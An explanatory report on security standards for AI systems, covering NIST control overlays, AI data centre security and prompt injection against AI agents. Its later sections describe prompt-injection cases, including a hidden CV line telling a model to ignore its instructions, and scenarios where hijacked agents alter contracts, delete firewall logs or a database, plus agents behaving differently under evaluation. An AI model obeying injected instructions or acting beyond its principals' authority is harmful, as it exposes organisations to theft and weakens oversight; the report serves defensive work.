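The company still has to make the hard decisions. Under SA-15(1), for instance, NIST does not expect organisations to deploy a model unless it meets their quality metrics. This statement is in the control's discussion, so it is not a firm rule, and organisations write their own metrics. The hiring company would have to decide how many applications with hidden keywords may get through before it rejects a model. If it sets no limit, it could deploy a model that fails every such test.

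Some pairings of controls with attacks also need explanation. SC-5(3) is meant to detect attempts to make a system unavailable, but the only attack listed beside it is model extraction. Unusually heavy use might be a sign of either, and the discussion mentions uncontrolled queries. But an attacker who sends queries slowly over several months could copy much of a model's behaviour without slowing the service.

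The outline is only a sample. NIST lists another 48 controls and enhancements that it may include, from component provenance to automatic voltage controls for power equipment, but doesn't say how it would tailor them. One of these, input validation (SI-10), looks like a more direct defence against the applicants' white text than any of the four controls that the outline pairs with evasion, because a company can strip out text that a human reader couldn't see. The finished overlay could therefore be much better than the sample, although 59 entries would be a lot for a small company. NIST asked workshop participants whether there was a "magic number" of controls beyond which the overlay would become overwhelming.

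The underlying list of attacks is also changing. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition of its taxonomy that focuses on agents and indexes attacks on them separately. Comments close on 18 December. The January outline refers to the 2025 edition, so NIST will need to recheck every pairing before it publishes an overlay based on the new edition.

### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also writing a less detailed document, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (the Cyber AI Profile, or NISTIR 8596), for organisations that want to set priorities before they choose controls. The preliminary draft from December 2025 follows the Cybersecurity Framework, NIST's general list of outcomes that a security programme should achieve. The controls in SP 800-53 instead describe what to do.

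The Profile covers the security of AI systems, the use of AI to defend an organisation, and protection from attackers who use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives power grids that balance loads with AI as an example of the first area. For each outcome, the draft gives a proposed priority from 1 to 3 in each area, along with considerations and references to other guidance. A company with no AI of its own could still use the part about attackers, but the overlays would be little help to it.

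The overlays and the Profile fit together reasonably well. A security chief could use the Profile to decide that the origin of training data deserves attention this year, and an engineer could then find the controls in an overlay. So far, though, only the January outline is available.

The Profile isn't finished either. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on it, during the January workshop and in writing. Three online working sessions followed in April and May 2026. In November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the page for the renamed project, listed the status as "Reviewing Comments".

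In a blog post about the workshop, NIST reports that participants asked for guidelines that were not too specific, because detailed ones would soon be out of date, but also wanted resources for implementation, especially for smaller organisations. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) lists both the Profile's stability over time and ideas for specific, risk-based guidance among the main themes. Splitting the work between a general profile and detailed overlays is a sensible way to meet both demands, but the overlays, which NIST will have to revise most often, are also furthest behind.

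### The Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix

A separate catalogue can have its own structure, and readers do not need to know SP 800-53 to use it. The Cloud Security Alliance developed one, the AI Controls Matrix, from its Cloud Controls Matrix and kept much of that document's layout. Version 1.1 has 18 domains, from audit and assurance to the management of laptops and other endpoints.

The matrix also divides responsibility among suppliers, a feature from cloud security that suits AI well because one company may train a model, another run it as a service, and a third build a product on it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released on 22 June, is for companies that develop, train and distribute models. Each control has a short specification, guidance shared among several kinds of provider, and guidance for the model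 provider. A customer can use this division to ask a supplier about the controls the supplier is responsible for, whereas an SP 800-53 overlay would leave the customer and supplier to work out who is responsible for each control.

Even in a catalogue written for AI, much of the wording is general. None of the six controls for audit and assurance mentions AI in its specification. The first, for example, requires a company to establish, document and maintain audit policies and to review them at least once a year, which could apply in any industry. The AI content is in the guidance for auditors, which covers topics such as the selection of training data and model validation. For independent assessments, the model provider's guidance largely repeats the shared guidance word for word.

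Audit may be the domain where AI makes the least difference, so these controls are a poor guide to the other 17. But NIST also kept the old text for the requirement and wrote new text for the explanation. The main difference in these examples is that the alliance sets fixed values, such as an independent assessment "at least annually", while NIST leaves blanks for the company to fill in.

### Management systems under ISO standards

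ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages its development and use of AI, including effects on people that are largely unrelated to security. Both require the organisation to assess its risks, decide how to treat them, audit its own work and correct what goes wrong.

Each standard has an annex of controls that a company compares with its own choices. The company writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and explains why it included or excluded each one. This gives it more freedom than a NIST baseline does. For example, a company that rents a chatbot could exclude controls on model training if it gives a reason an auditor will accept.

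A certificate shows that an accredited auditor found a working management process, but not that the process led to any particular defence against data poisoning. Two hiring companies could both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates even if only one had ever tested its model with hidden keywords. A customer who cares about such attacks should therefore ask for the statement of applicability and the test results as well as the certificate.

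ISO/IEC 27090 is meant to add more AI-specific guidance on security threats to AI systems. Because it is only guidance, a company can't be certified to it. It was still a draft in 2025, so anyone citing it in a contract should first confirm its current stage with ISO.

Organisations can combine these documents, as their publishers expect. The Cloud Security Alliance tells providers to align their audits with both ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001. A company with an ISO management system could use it to decide which risks matter, then take controls from the matrix or SP 800-53.

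### The case for inheritance

Victoria Pillitteri, who presents the overlay project for NIST, has described AI systems as in many ways "just smart software, fancy software with a little bit extra", according to OODA Loop's *NIST's AI guidance pushes cybersecurity boundaries*. If that is right, security teams should keep their existing controls and concentrate on what AI adds. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to be largely similar to those for other software, and note that organisations could keep using NIST's existing procedures for assessing controls.

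The practical argument for adapting an existing catalogue holds even if AI isn't ordinary software. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* points out that many organisations already have people and processes for planning SP 800-53 controls and checking whether they work. If NIST created a new catalogue for AI, an agency would have to retrain its assessors, explain to suppliers how the two catalogues fit together, and resolve differences in terminology.

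Organisations that would have to follow the rules mostly agree with extending existing frameworks. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 comments that NIST received in March on the security of AI agents. This was the most common position, supported by Amazon, Microsoft, the trade association ITI and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, among others. Many of the same commenters regarded agents as fundamentally different from both traditional software and chatbots, but saw no contradiction between that view and extending an existing framework.

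This agreement is good evidence that inheritance is convenient but weaker evidence that it is safe. Large companies have already paid for the existing system and would have to pay again for a new one. Small developers may disagree. ACT, an association of app makers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the capacity of the largest cloud companies.

Building on a known catalogue also helps with contracts, because a buyer can cite a control by number and both sides can look it up. NIST says its overlays are voluntary, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect NIST standards on agent security to become hard to avoid. Courts may treat them as the measure of reasonable care, and government buyers and insurers may require them. A vague discussion paragraph, which does little harm in a voluntary guide, could then determine who pays after a breach.

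An overlay should also make it easy to see what AI adds. In the January outline, each entry shows whether the control is in the moderate baseline, and a summary table shows which parts NIST has changed. A security manager can quickly see that SC-7(10) is an addition and AC-6 is not. With a separate AI catalogue, the manager would have to compare it with the original line by line. However, NIST was not sure the overlay's structure worked, and asked workshop participants whether it helped them tell AI-specific material from inherited material.

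### Assumptions that come with the catalogue

Existing controls also carry over old assumptions about the systems they protect. *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a comment to NIST from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, makes this objection in the most detail. It argues that federal frameworks were written for software that carries out predefined instructions, and that SP 800-53 depends on being able to log actions and attribute them to particular actors, which becomes very difficult when agents create other agents.

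Suppose an agency's AI agent starts three others to finish a job, and one of them deletes a database. The log may show which account gave the command, but not whose instruction led to the deletion or which of the four agents misunderstood it. The agency would then have met the requirement to keep a log without being able to trace responsibility for the deletion, which is the log's purpose.

Companies that favour inheriting existing controls have found similar problems. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. US law defines an incident partly as something that endangers information or systems "without lawful authority". An agent that deletes the wrong files with its own valid permissions may not meet that part of the definition, so staff who follow existing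 procedures might not report it.

NIST's own choice of baseline has the same effect. Its baselines do not cover insiders or advanced persistent threats, so an overlay that starts from the moderate baseline omits both unless NIST adds them. This may not matter to the hiring company, but a company with valuable model weights could follow the overlay carefully without learning that the baseline omits the attackers who most threaten it.

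NIST asked workshop participants what "implicit assumptions" the moderate baseline brought with it, and whether any gaps should be addressed in the overlay, in SP 800-53 itself or in a companion document. The choice should depend on which systems have the gap. For example, if ordinary software can also start other programs that act under borrowed authority, a better rule on attribution belongs in SP 800-53, where everyone will see it.

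Despite these objections, FDD calls the overlay project the right way to close the gaps for agents and asks NIST to speed it up, with temporary guidance for agencies that can't wait. FDD and NIST both want to extend SP 800-53, but FDD doubts that NIST can do so just by explaining how the old controls apply.

### Compliance without a threat model

A company could also implement every control in an overlay without asking who might attack it. NIST has already chosen the attacks for a typical hiring system and paired them with controls, so the company has little reason to repeat the analysis for its own applicants, suppliers and staff.

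FDD recommends reversing the order, using a method from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, that starts with outcomes an organisation cannot accept. The organisation works out how each outcome could happen and redesigns the system to make that outcome impossible. FDD argues that most failures of AI agents come from giving them authority they should never have had, rather than from faults in the model.

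The hiring company might consider it unacceptable for the system to reject thousands of qualified people before anyone notices. An attacker could cause this by poisoning the model, but so could a careless update. The company could require a person to approve any batch in which the rejection rate is more than ten percentage points above normal, which would work whatever caused the rise. Someone who started with the attack list might never have thought of this measure.

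FDD acknowledges that the method is limited to clearly defined scenarios and that people are bad at imagining all the ways a system can fail, so it proposes combining the method with monitoring and human oversight. A catalogue can partly make up for this limit, because a company can adopt general controls such as least privilege before it finishes its analysis.

The two approaches can work together if the company names its worst outcomes before it starts using the overlay. NIST could encourage this by asking users to record those outcomes, and the attackers they expect, before they tailor it.

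NIST could also make better use of the assumptions line in each worked control in the January outline. Most of these lines list ordinary IT measures that should be in place. For SI-4(2), the assumption is that monitoring tools can "analyze all IT-related activity", which few companies could confirm. It would be more useful to state that the control fails if the monitoring tools can't read the model's inputs and outputs, because an engineer could check for that problem and fix it.

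## Where AI data centres depart from a catalogue's assumptions

Monitoring everything on the network is even harder in data centres that train large AI models than in an office, because the machines exchange far more data than ordinary security tools can read. Other assumptions behind SP 800-53 also fail in these data centres, including some about the building itself.

Two US think tanks agree on much of the problem but recommend different remedies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards with the needs of a single-owner data centre that trains frontier models. The foundation wants to adapt SP 800-53, while IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* calls for a new standard. NIST published its own analysis, Guo and Tomlinson's draft of SP 800-239, in July 2026.

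### How a training cluster works

Training a large model takes more computing than one chip can supply, so companies split the work among thousands of accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do many calculations at once. In a typical step, each accelerator processes part of the training data and calculates how the weights should change. The accelerators then combine their results and start the next step. A training run can last for months, and one failed machine can delay all the others.

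Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into four zones:

| Zone | What happens there | How it differs from a scientific supercomputer |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Accelerators train and run models | Accelerators are packed more densely and exchange data in sudden bursts |
| Data storage | Disks hold training data, models and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) | The zone holds vast amounts of raw video, images and documents, and exchanges data with outside systems |
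| Access | People log in, and data enters and leaves | A gateway also receives, checks and routes requests to the models |
| Management | Administrators configure and monitor the machines | Staff do more logging, threat detection and compliance work |

An engineer who wants to train a model logs in through the access zone. Software in the management zone assigns machines in the computing zone, which read data from the storage zone and write checkpoints back to it.

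### From supercomputers to AI data centres

The four zones come from NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security* (2024), which analyses threats to supercomputers. NIST then wrote an overlay for these machines. The draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), started with the 287 controls and enhancements in the moderate baseline, added one, and tailored 60 of the resulting 288. The final version (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in May, uses the same baseline and also tailors 60.

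Guo and Tomlinson start from both documents and compare the architecture, hardware, software, workflows and storage of a supercomputer with those of an AI data centre. They then describe the threats that result from the differences under 14 headings. For example, the public may be able to query a model in an AI data centre, so the access zone has to deal with people who try to copy the model through their queries.

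Reusing the supercomputer overlay saves NIST from repeating years of work, but the overlay reflects what research centres can tolerate. Two clusters can have similar machines and hold data of very different value. The overlay shows which controls are hard to apply at this scale, but its compromises may be too lenient for a company with frontier weights.

### Traffic between accelerators

Office security depends heavily on inspecting traffic that enters or leaves the network. The control AC-4, information flow enforcement, requires an organisation to enforce rules about where information may travel, and organisations commonly do this with a firewall at the network's edge.

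Most traffic in a training cluster stays inside the cluster. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the networks between accelerators have no points where security staff could inspect traffic or enforce rules. Suppose a company has 20,000 accelerators, each with a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. At full speed, they would send 8 million gigabits per second. If one security device could inspect 1,000 gigabits per second, the company would need 8,000 devices, and any delay they added would slow training.

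Guo and colleagues suggest inspecting a copy of heavy traffic between a supercomputer and the outside world while the original continues unimpeded. This lets the company detect an attack, but the data may have reached its destination by the time anyone reads the alert. They also concede that encrypting internal traffic, which SC-8(1) would normally require, may not be feasible. Instead, they propose a private network that outside machines can't reach directly, but this does little against an intruder who already controls a machine inside.

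The edge of the network still matters, because a thief has to get terabytes of weights out of the building. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security centres can limit how fast data enters and leaves, and Thiergart and colleagues go further in their SL5 draft by proposing an isolated network. IAPS warns that thieves could also send weights out through the separate network administrators use to manage the machines, so limiting the main connection is not enough.

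### Management controllers and firmware

That network connects small processors called baseboard management controllers, one on each server's main circuit board. An administrator can use them to restart a server, change how it boots or update its firmware, the low-level software built into its components. The controllers work independently of the server's operating system, so security software on the server may not detect what an intruder does through them.

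An ordinary incident plan can treat a compromised server as a single damaged machine that staff disconnect and reinstall. In a cluster, an intruder who reaches the management network may be able to alter thousands of servers. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as a "Tier-0 network", meaning one in the most protected class, with restricted routes to the controllers and monitoring where possible.

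The supercomputer overlay by Guo and colleagues covers part of this. It restricts the management zone to system administrators and keeps the zone's access routes separate from those of users. But it lets organisations limit the second login factor, such as a code from a phone, to entry to the system. Unless an organisation also requires one between zones, someone who takes over an administrator's session could move between machines under the same identity without being asked for a second factor again.

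Guo and Tomlinson recommend zero trust, in which every user, device and program must continuously prove its identity and permissions. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the lighter checks in the earlier overlay. NIST will have to decide which rule applies to administrators of AI clusters. The value of the model weights is a good reason to choose the stricter one.

Firmware also poses a problem for SI-7, the control that requires organisations to detect unauthorised changes to software, firmware and information. Malicious firmware can hide from a checking program that runs in the operating system, because that program depends on the firmware beneath it. Such firmware can also survive a complete reinstallation of the operating system or replacement of the disk.

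As a defence, Guo and Tomlinson propose a hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant component that verifies software before it runs. This works against an intruder who replaces approved firmware, but wouldn't help if a supplier had approved firmware that already contained a backdoor.

Controls such as SR-6 require a company to assess its suppliers. Guo and colleagues left the whole supply chain family of controls unchanged in their draft. A buyer of office laptops who dislikes one manufacturer's answers can go to another, but the Foundation for American Innovation points out that buyers of AI hardware have less leverage because there are so few vendors. A company might find a serious weakness through a thorough SR-6 assessment and still have to buy the chips.

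### Checkpoints as backups and copies of the model

With thousands of accelerators, hardware failures can occur daily or even hourly, so a company saves checkpoints to resume from the latest one instead of starting again. Saving one every hour during a 60-day run produces 1,440 checkpoints. A thief who steals one from the last day gets a model almost as good as the finished one.

The supercomputer overlay's guidance on backups fits AI data centres badly. On CP-1, the contingency planning control, Guo and colleagues observe that full backups may cost too much and that intermediate results often have "little innate value". That is reasonable for a weather simulation, which can be rerun from the original measurements. A checkpoint saved during AI training is also an intermediate result, but it may be among the most valuable files the company owns.

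The guidance on SI-7 has a similar weakness. It limits the control to system software, firmware and system information, and excludes information that users manage themselves, which could easily include a research team's checkpoints. It also describes regular checks of an entire large file system as infeasible, so an assessor might accept that nobody checks the checkpoints at all.

The company could treat checkpoints differently from other data on the disks by calculating a digital fingerprint of each one when saving it and storing the fingerprint on another system. Before resuming training, it could recalculate the fingerprint and check that the two match. This would reveal changes made after the save, but not poisoning that affected the model earlier.

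The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system, with strong controls on access and integrity. An overlay should include this recommendation under backup controls as well as access control. Otherwise, backup staff may make extra copies for reliability without realising that each needs the same protection as the finished weights.

### The cost of stopping

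IR-4, the incident-handling control, requires an organisation to be able to contain an attack and recover from it. Containment may mean disconnecting a few laptops in an office, but in an AI data centre it may mean stopping thousands of accelerators. If a company values each of its 20,000 accelerators at $2 an hour, stopping them all costs $40,000 an hour, or $960,000 a day.

Recovery can cost more than the shutdown. If investigators find that an intruder has been in the cluster for three weeks, the company may no longer trust any checkpoint from that period. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint would waste about $20 million of computing. Managers will be tempted to keep training while they look for more evidence, which gives the intruder more time.

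Guo and colleagues did not tailor any of the incident response controls. They did address the related problem of patching under SI-2, where they note that a job may run for longer than the organisation's deadline for fixing flaws. They say only that such jobs need "special handling". A company with a 30-day deadline and a 60-day run must interrupt the run, update machines in turn or leave a known flaw unfixed after the deadline.

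Frequent hardware failures also make attacks harder to recognise. Guo and Tomlinson describe silent data corruption, in which a defective chip produces wrong results without reporting an error. Sabotage could look much the same, so an engineer might replace the chip without alerting the security team.

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes shared categories for AI incidents, including stolen weights and poisoned checkpoints, with a response plan for each. The company should settle in advance who can stop a run and on what evidence, so that staff don't have to argue about it during an incident while the cost rises by $40,000 an hour.

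### Signals that leave the building

Electronics give off electromagnetic signals, and the power they draw varies with what they are doing. A well-equipped attacker may be able to measure these and work out secrets such as encryption keys. IAPS thinks current AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks. Its assessment is tentative because manufacturers keep their designs secret, which also makes the hardware hard for independent researchers to study.

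SP 800-53 control PE-19 covers information leakage through electromagnetic signals. NIST includes it in none of the three baselines, presumably because few organisations face attackers who would make the effort to intercept these signals. The Foundation for American Innovation likewise found that data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient protection against such leakage outside classified environments.

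For a company worried about state attackers, leaving the control out makes less sense. According to NIST's (2026) agenda for a July 2026 workshop, the SL5 Task Force was due to present AI705, an overlay that would adapt the US intelligence community's rules for secure rooms to AI data centres. The overlay would still inherit controls, but from a different catalogue, one written for classified buildings.

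### What NIST's draft proposes and leaves out

Guo and Tomlinson propose measures in six areas. Besides zero trust and trusted hardware, they recommend the following:

- Stronger protection of the access zone, including logs of questions and answers that could reveal an attempt to copy a model.
- Extensive monitoring and records that auditors can use.
- Human approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into service.
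- Training software that can recover from faults without repeating the whole run.
- Security and testing built into the centre from the start.

The draft also recommends confidential computing, partly because several parties may share the same machines without trusting one another. The customer wants to keep its data private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to protect the data centre from malicious code that either might run. Isolating data from the operator helps the customer and the model's owner, but it can limit what the operator can monitor, and the draft doesn't resolve that conflict.

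Guo and Tomlinson's draft also doesn't pair its threats with numbered controls. An engineer can learn from it that management controllers are dangerous, but not which control enhancements to adopt or what values to put in their blanks. The draft is a threat analysis with basic recommendations, and NIST intends to build more detailed guidelines on it.

Guo and Tomlinson also limit their scope to the computing environment, leaving the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling equipment, the supply chain and personnel to a related initiative. An attacker who shuts down the cooling can stop a training run without access to the servers. Guo and Tomlinson describe supply chain attacks and insiders as threats, but do not include the full set of defences against them.

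As in the draft European standard, a split in scope can leave gaps. For instance, management controllers collect temperature readings that the staff who run the cooling may also need. If the team that runs the controllers and the team that runs the cooling each assume that the other protects the connection between their systems, an attacker could use it to move from one system to the other.

### An overlay, a new standard, or both

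The Foundation for American Innovation surveyed NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 and AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 27001 and the Cloud Security Alliance's matrices, among others. Its main finding is that these standards were not designed for AI training. It says they are not wrong or insufficient for their original purposes, however, and calls many of their control families "foundational" to ordinary data centres and company IT.

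The supercomputer overlay supports that view. Guo and colleagues left 228 of its 288 controls and enhancements unchanged, including the basic requirement for least privilege. Some of the controls they tailored also suit AI well. For example, their version of SC-4 requires a centre to clear a user's data from an accelerator before assigning the accelerator to someone else, which addresses a leak that Guo and Tomlinson later describe in AI data centres. But the unchanged controls don't always fit well, as the incident response family shows.

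For the near term, the foundation recommends an overlay on the high baseline that documents where accelerator and management networks need substitute controls. The baseline matters for management controllers because the moderate one omits AC-6(3), which limits privileged commands over a network. If NIST builds its AI guidelines on the supercomputer overlay, it should reconsider starting from the moderate baseline. Even the high baseline omits PE-19, so overlay writers would have to add it.

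Drawing on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, IAPS proposes a new standard with several phases. The first would set out current best practice, and later phases would raise the requirements to the level needed to defend against states. NIST would write the standard with the defence and homeland security departments, the NSA and industry. Governments could then cite it in purchasing and export rules, and companies could use it to demonstrate their security to insurers and customers. An overlay could serve some of these purposes too, but a buyer may find it easier to ask for compliance with phase two than to interpret hundreds of tailored controls.

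The two proposals are compatible in the short term, since the foundation intends its recommendations as a stopgap until an AI-specific standard exists. They differ more on the long term, because the foundation also wants overlays and profiles to be the main route to standardisation. NIST has kept both options open. The speakers listed for its July workshop included Lisa Thiergart on the SL5 overlay, Jair Aguirre on a RAND standard for SL3, and Bennett Tomlinson on a framework for an AI data centre standard.

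Using a new standard alongside SP 800-53 makes sense if the new standard refers to SP 800-53 for ordinary controls and adds requirements only where the existing ones fail. Companies would then not have to prove compliance with the same login rules twice. Neither document can supply missing technology, such as a way to inspect traffic between accelerators at full speed, so IAPS also asks governments to fund research, including work on chips that leak less information through their emissions.

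The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), warns that the contents of SP 800-239 may later appear in government contracts. The firm also observes that the draft calls security a shared responsibility but emphasises the duties of data centre operators more than those of customers and model owners.

The order of the phases matters because companies are building these centres now. IAPS argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later. A company can tighten its login rules after the building opens, but it can't easily shield a finished hall or reroute the cables in its walls. If protection against states comes only in the last phase, many centres built under the first may never be able to provide that protection. The first phase should therefore include the requirements for walls, cables and room layout, even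 if the strictest rules for software and staff come later.

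## Prompt injection and controls for AI agents

An attacker can carry out a prompt injection without breaking into anything, by sending a company an email containing instructions that the company's own AI agent reads and follows. Shielded walls and a separate management network keep intruders away from a model, but they do not prevent this attack.

Unless a framework explains how prompt injection works, readers will have to guess which defence fits, even if the framework lists the attack and gives it an identifier. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article by David C published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (December 2025), says that many web security specialists wrongly assume the attack works like SQL injection, an older problem with a well-known fix.

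### SQL injection and its cure

SQL is a language in which programs give commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by typing a name. A careless programmer might build each command by joining the shop's words to the customer's:

find the orders of + *whatever the customer typed*

An attacker can type a name, then the characters that mark the end of a name, then a command. The database receives a single line of text and can't distinguish the part the programmer wrote from the part the attacker typed. It may run the attacker's command and return every customer's records.

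The cure is a parameterised query. The program sends the command with a gap in it, and sends the customer's text separately:

command: find the orders of [gap]
value for the gap: *whatever the customer typed*

The database interprets the command before it reads the value. If the value contains another command, the database searches for a customer with that text as their name and finds nobody. The attack fails even if the shop doesn't recognise it.

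David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. Reaching that point took a decade of break-ins, because most sites started using databases before they adopted the fix. He fears that companies are repeating this pattern with generative AI.

### Why a language model has no such gap

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given all the tokens so far:

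*P*(next token | *t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ)

Suppose a model is asked to summarize a stranger's email. The first 200 tokens of its input are the developer's instructions, and the next 800 are the email. All 1,000 go into the same calculation, with no separate place for data. The developer can mark where the email starts and ends, and training can teach the model to give the developer's part more weight. Both change the probabilities of the model's outputs, but neither stops the email from affecting what the model does, because the model couldn't summarize an email that had no effect on it.

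A hiring system that uses a language model needs different controls from one that uses a predictive model, even though hidden white text in a CV looks the same to an auditor in both cases. In the hiring system in NIST's overlay outline, applicants who hide keywords in white text may get a higher score from a predictive model, but the keywords can do nothing worse. In David C's version, the applicant hides a sentence telling a language model to ignore its instructions and approve the CV. If that model can also send email or open personnel files, a different hidden sentence could make it do those things.

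David C suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a security term for a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix.

This argument depends on how current models work, so a new kind of model could invalidate it. But the theoretical result in NIST's attack taxonomy, that every behaviour a model can produce has some prompt that will trigger it, supports the same conclusion. A company that deploys an assistant this year should assume that some injections will succeed.

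### SI-3(8) and the comparison with SQL

Under SI-3(8), an enhancement in SP 800-53, organisations list unauthorised operating system commands and detect attempts to run them. In its January 2026 outline, NIST adds a discussion of AI, saying that software that takes in data should check whether anyone is submitting system-level commands, "much in the way that SQL injection attacks are identified".

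The outline covers only predictive AI, and its advice to detect commands in input data is reasonable for such systems. A model that predicts when a pump will fail takes temperature and vibration readings as input, so a command in the temperature field is obviously out of place. Commands also follow a strict grammar that software can recognise. NIST acknowledges that a submitted command may be unable to run, but wants organisations to detect it anyway because the system's response could help an attacker plan the next attempt.

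Even for predictive AI, the comparison relies on the weaker of the two defences against SQL injection, detecting suspicious input, which catches only some attacks. Parameterised queries also work against attacks that go undetected.

A malicious instruction to a language model needs no special grammar. "Please send the March invoices to our new accountant" could be a routine request from a manager or an attempted theft by a stranger, and a filter that checks only the text can't distinguish the two. Blocking known phrases doesn't help much either, since an attacker can reword them in many ways.

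The comparison with SQL injection could also lead people to stop too early. A programmer can reasonably consider SQL injection dealt with once every query is parameterised, but a security manager who assumes the same of prompt injection after buying a prompt filter will leave the agent's access to tools unchanged.

NIST has not yet published its volumes on generative AI and agents, so it has not made this mistake. If it reuses the SI-3(8) paragraph in those volumes, it should remove the reference to SQL and state that every filter will miss some instructions.

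### Filters reduce the rate, permissions limit the damage

A rough formula shows what each kind of control contributes:

expected loss = *n* × *p* × *L*

*n* is the number of malicious messages, *p* is the chance that each one succeeds, and *L* is the loss from each successful attack. A filter lowers *p*, and limits on what the agent can read, change and send lower *L*.

Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of malicious emails and an attacker sends 200. The chance that at least one succeeds is

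1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better, and one who sends the same email 200 times may do worse. Either way, the attacker chooses *n*, and email costs almost nothing. The company chooses *L* when it decides which tools to connect. If a success can empty the bank account, a 99 per cent filter is poor protection. If a success can only add a false entry to a calendar, the same filter may be more than enough.

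David C advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, which are rules in ordinary software that give the same result every time. He tells them to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. He also repeats a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers should have only the tools the company would give a stranger.

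The rule is stricter than anything in the least privilege control. AC-6(8) sets a similar limit by capping software at its user's privileges. The user of an email assistant is the employee who owns the mailbox, so an assistant with all of that employee's rights would comply, even though the rights that matter in a prompt injection are those of whoever wrote the email.

Filters are still worth having. Microsoft researchers found that marking outside text as data made injection harder, according to David C. Input controls can "partially mitigate" many common risks, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote jointly. In its August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, NIST likewise judges that guardrails in the model alone are not yet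 fully equipped to handle the security problems of agents.

The specialists agree on this, but none of them gives a success rate. A company should be careful with any rate it sees elsewhere. The six agencies warn that results from existing agent tests can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real use. Agents may also behave differently during evaluation. A supplier's figure of 99 per cent therefore applies only to the attacks the supplier tested, and a determined attacker will look for others.

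### The joint government guidance on agents

The six agencies published their guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026). They group the risks of agents under privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability, then list practices for designing, developing, deploying and operating agents. Their general advice is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access.

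The scenarios are the best parts because they explain mechanisms. In one, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action.

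In another scenario, an agent that installs software updates can write to any file on the company's machines. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the insider isn't in the privileged IT group.

In both cases the agent had permission for what it did, but the person behind the request did not. A control that checks only the agent's permissions would allow both attacks. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend a central service that checks identity and authorisation for each request. If a system checks only at start-up, an attacker can use an old "allow" decision to do something the company would now refuse.

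Several of the other practices are just as specific:

- Agents cannot change their own privileges.
- Designers or operators decide which actions need human approval, and agents have no say in it.
- Requests to delete logs wait until a person has reviewed them.
- Agents use temporary credentials for privileged actions, issued only when needed.

Elsewhere the guidance is as open as SP 800-53. It tells organisations to limit an agent's privileges to the minimum its task requires but, like AC-6, leaves them to decide what that minimum is. It also presents prompt filters and permission limits in similar lists of good practice. The main sign that filters are less reliable is the word "partially", which readers who skip to the bullet points will miss.

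The agencies recommend OWASP's work and MITRE ATLAS for threat modelling. OWASP's top ten for agentic applications is a suitable starting point because it lists goal hijacking first, which is the usual aim of a prompt injection against an agent. A company still needs other guidance on which account the agent should use and who can approve a payment.

### NIST's work on agent identity and authorisation

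In January, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, which it said "may be susceptible to hijacking". It then planned listening sessions with the financial services, health care and education sectors, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The answers are meant to inform later standards, so this work doesn't yet provide controls for security teams to use.

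A separate NIST project deals with who an agent is and what it may do. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, proposed to adapt existing identity standards to agents inside companies. Agents from untrusted outside sources are beyond the project's initial scope. The February concept paper covers five areas:

| Area | What it would let a company do |
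|---|---|
| Identification | Tell agents apart from people |
| Authorisation | Grant rights to an agent and enforce them |
| Delegation | Link an agent to the person it acts for |
| Logging | Link each action to the agent that took it |
| Tracking data flows | Record where prompts and other inputs came from, and use this when deciding what the agent may do |

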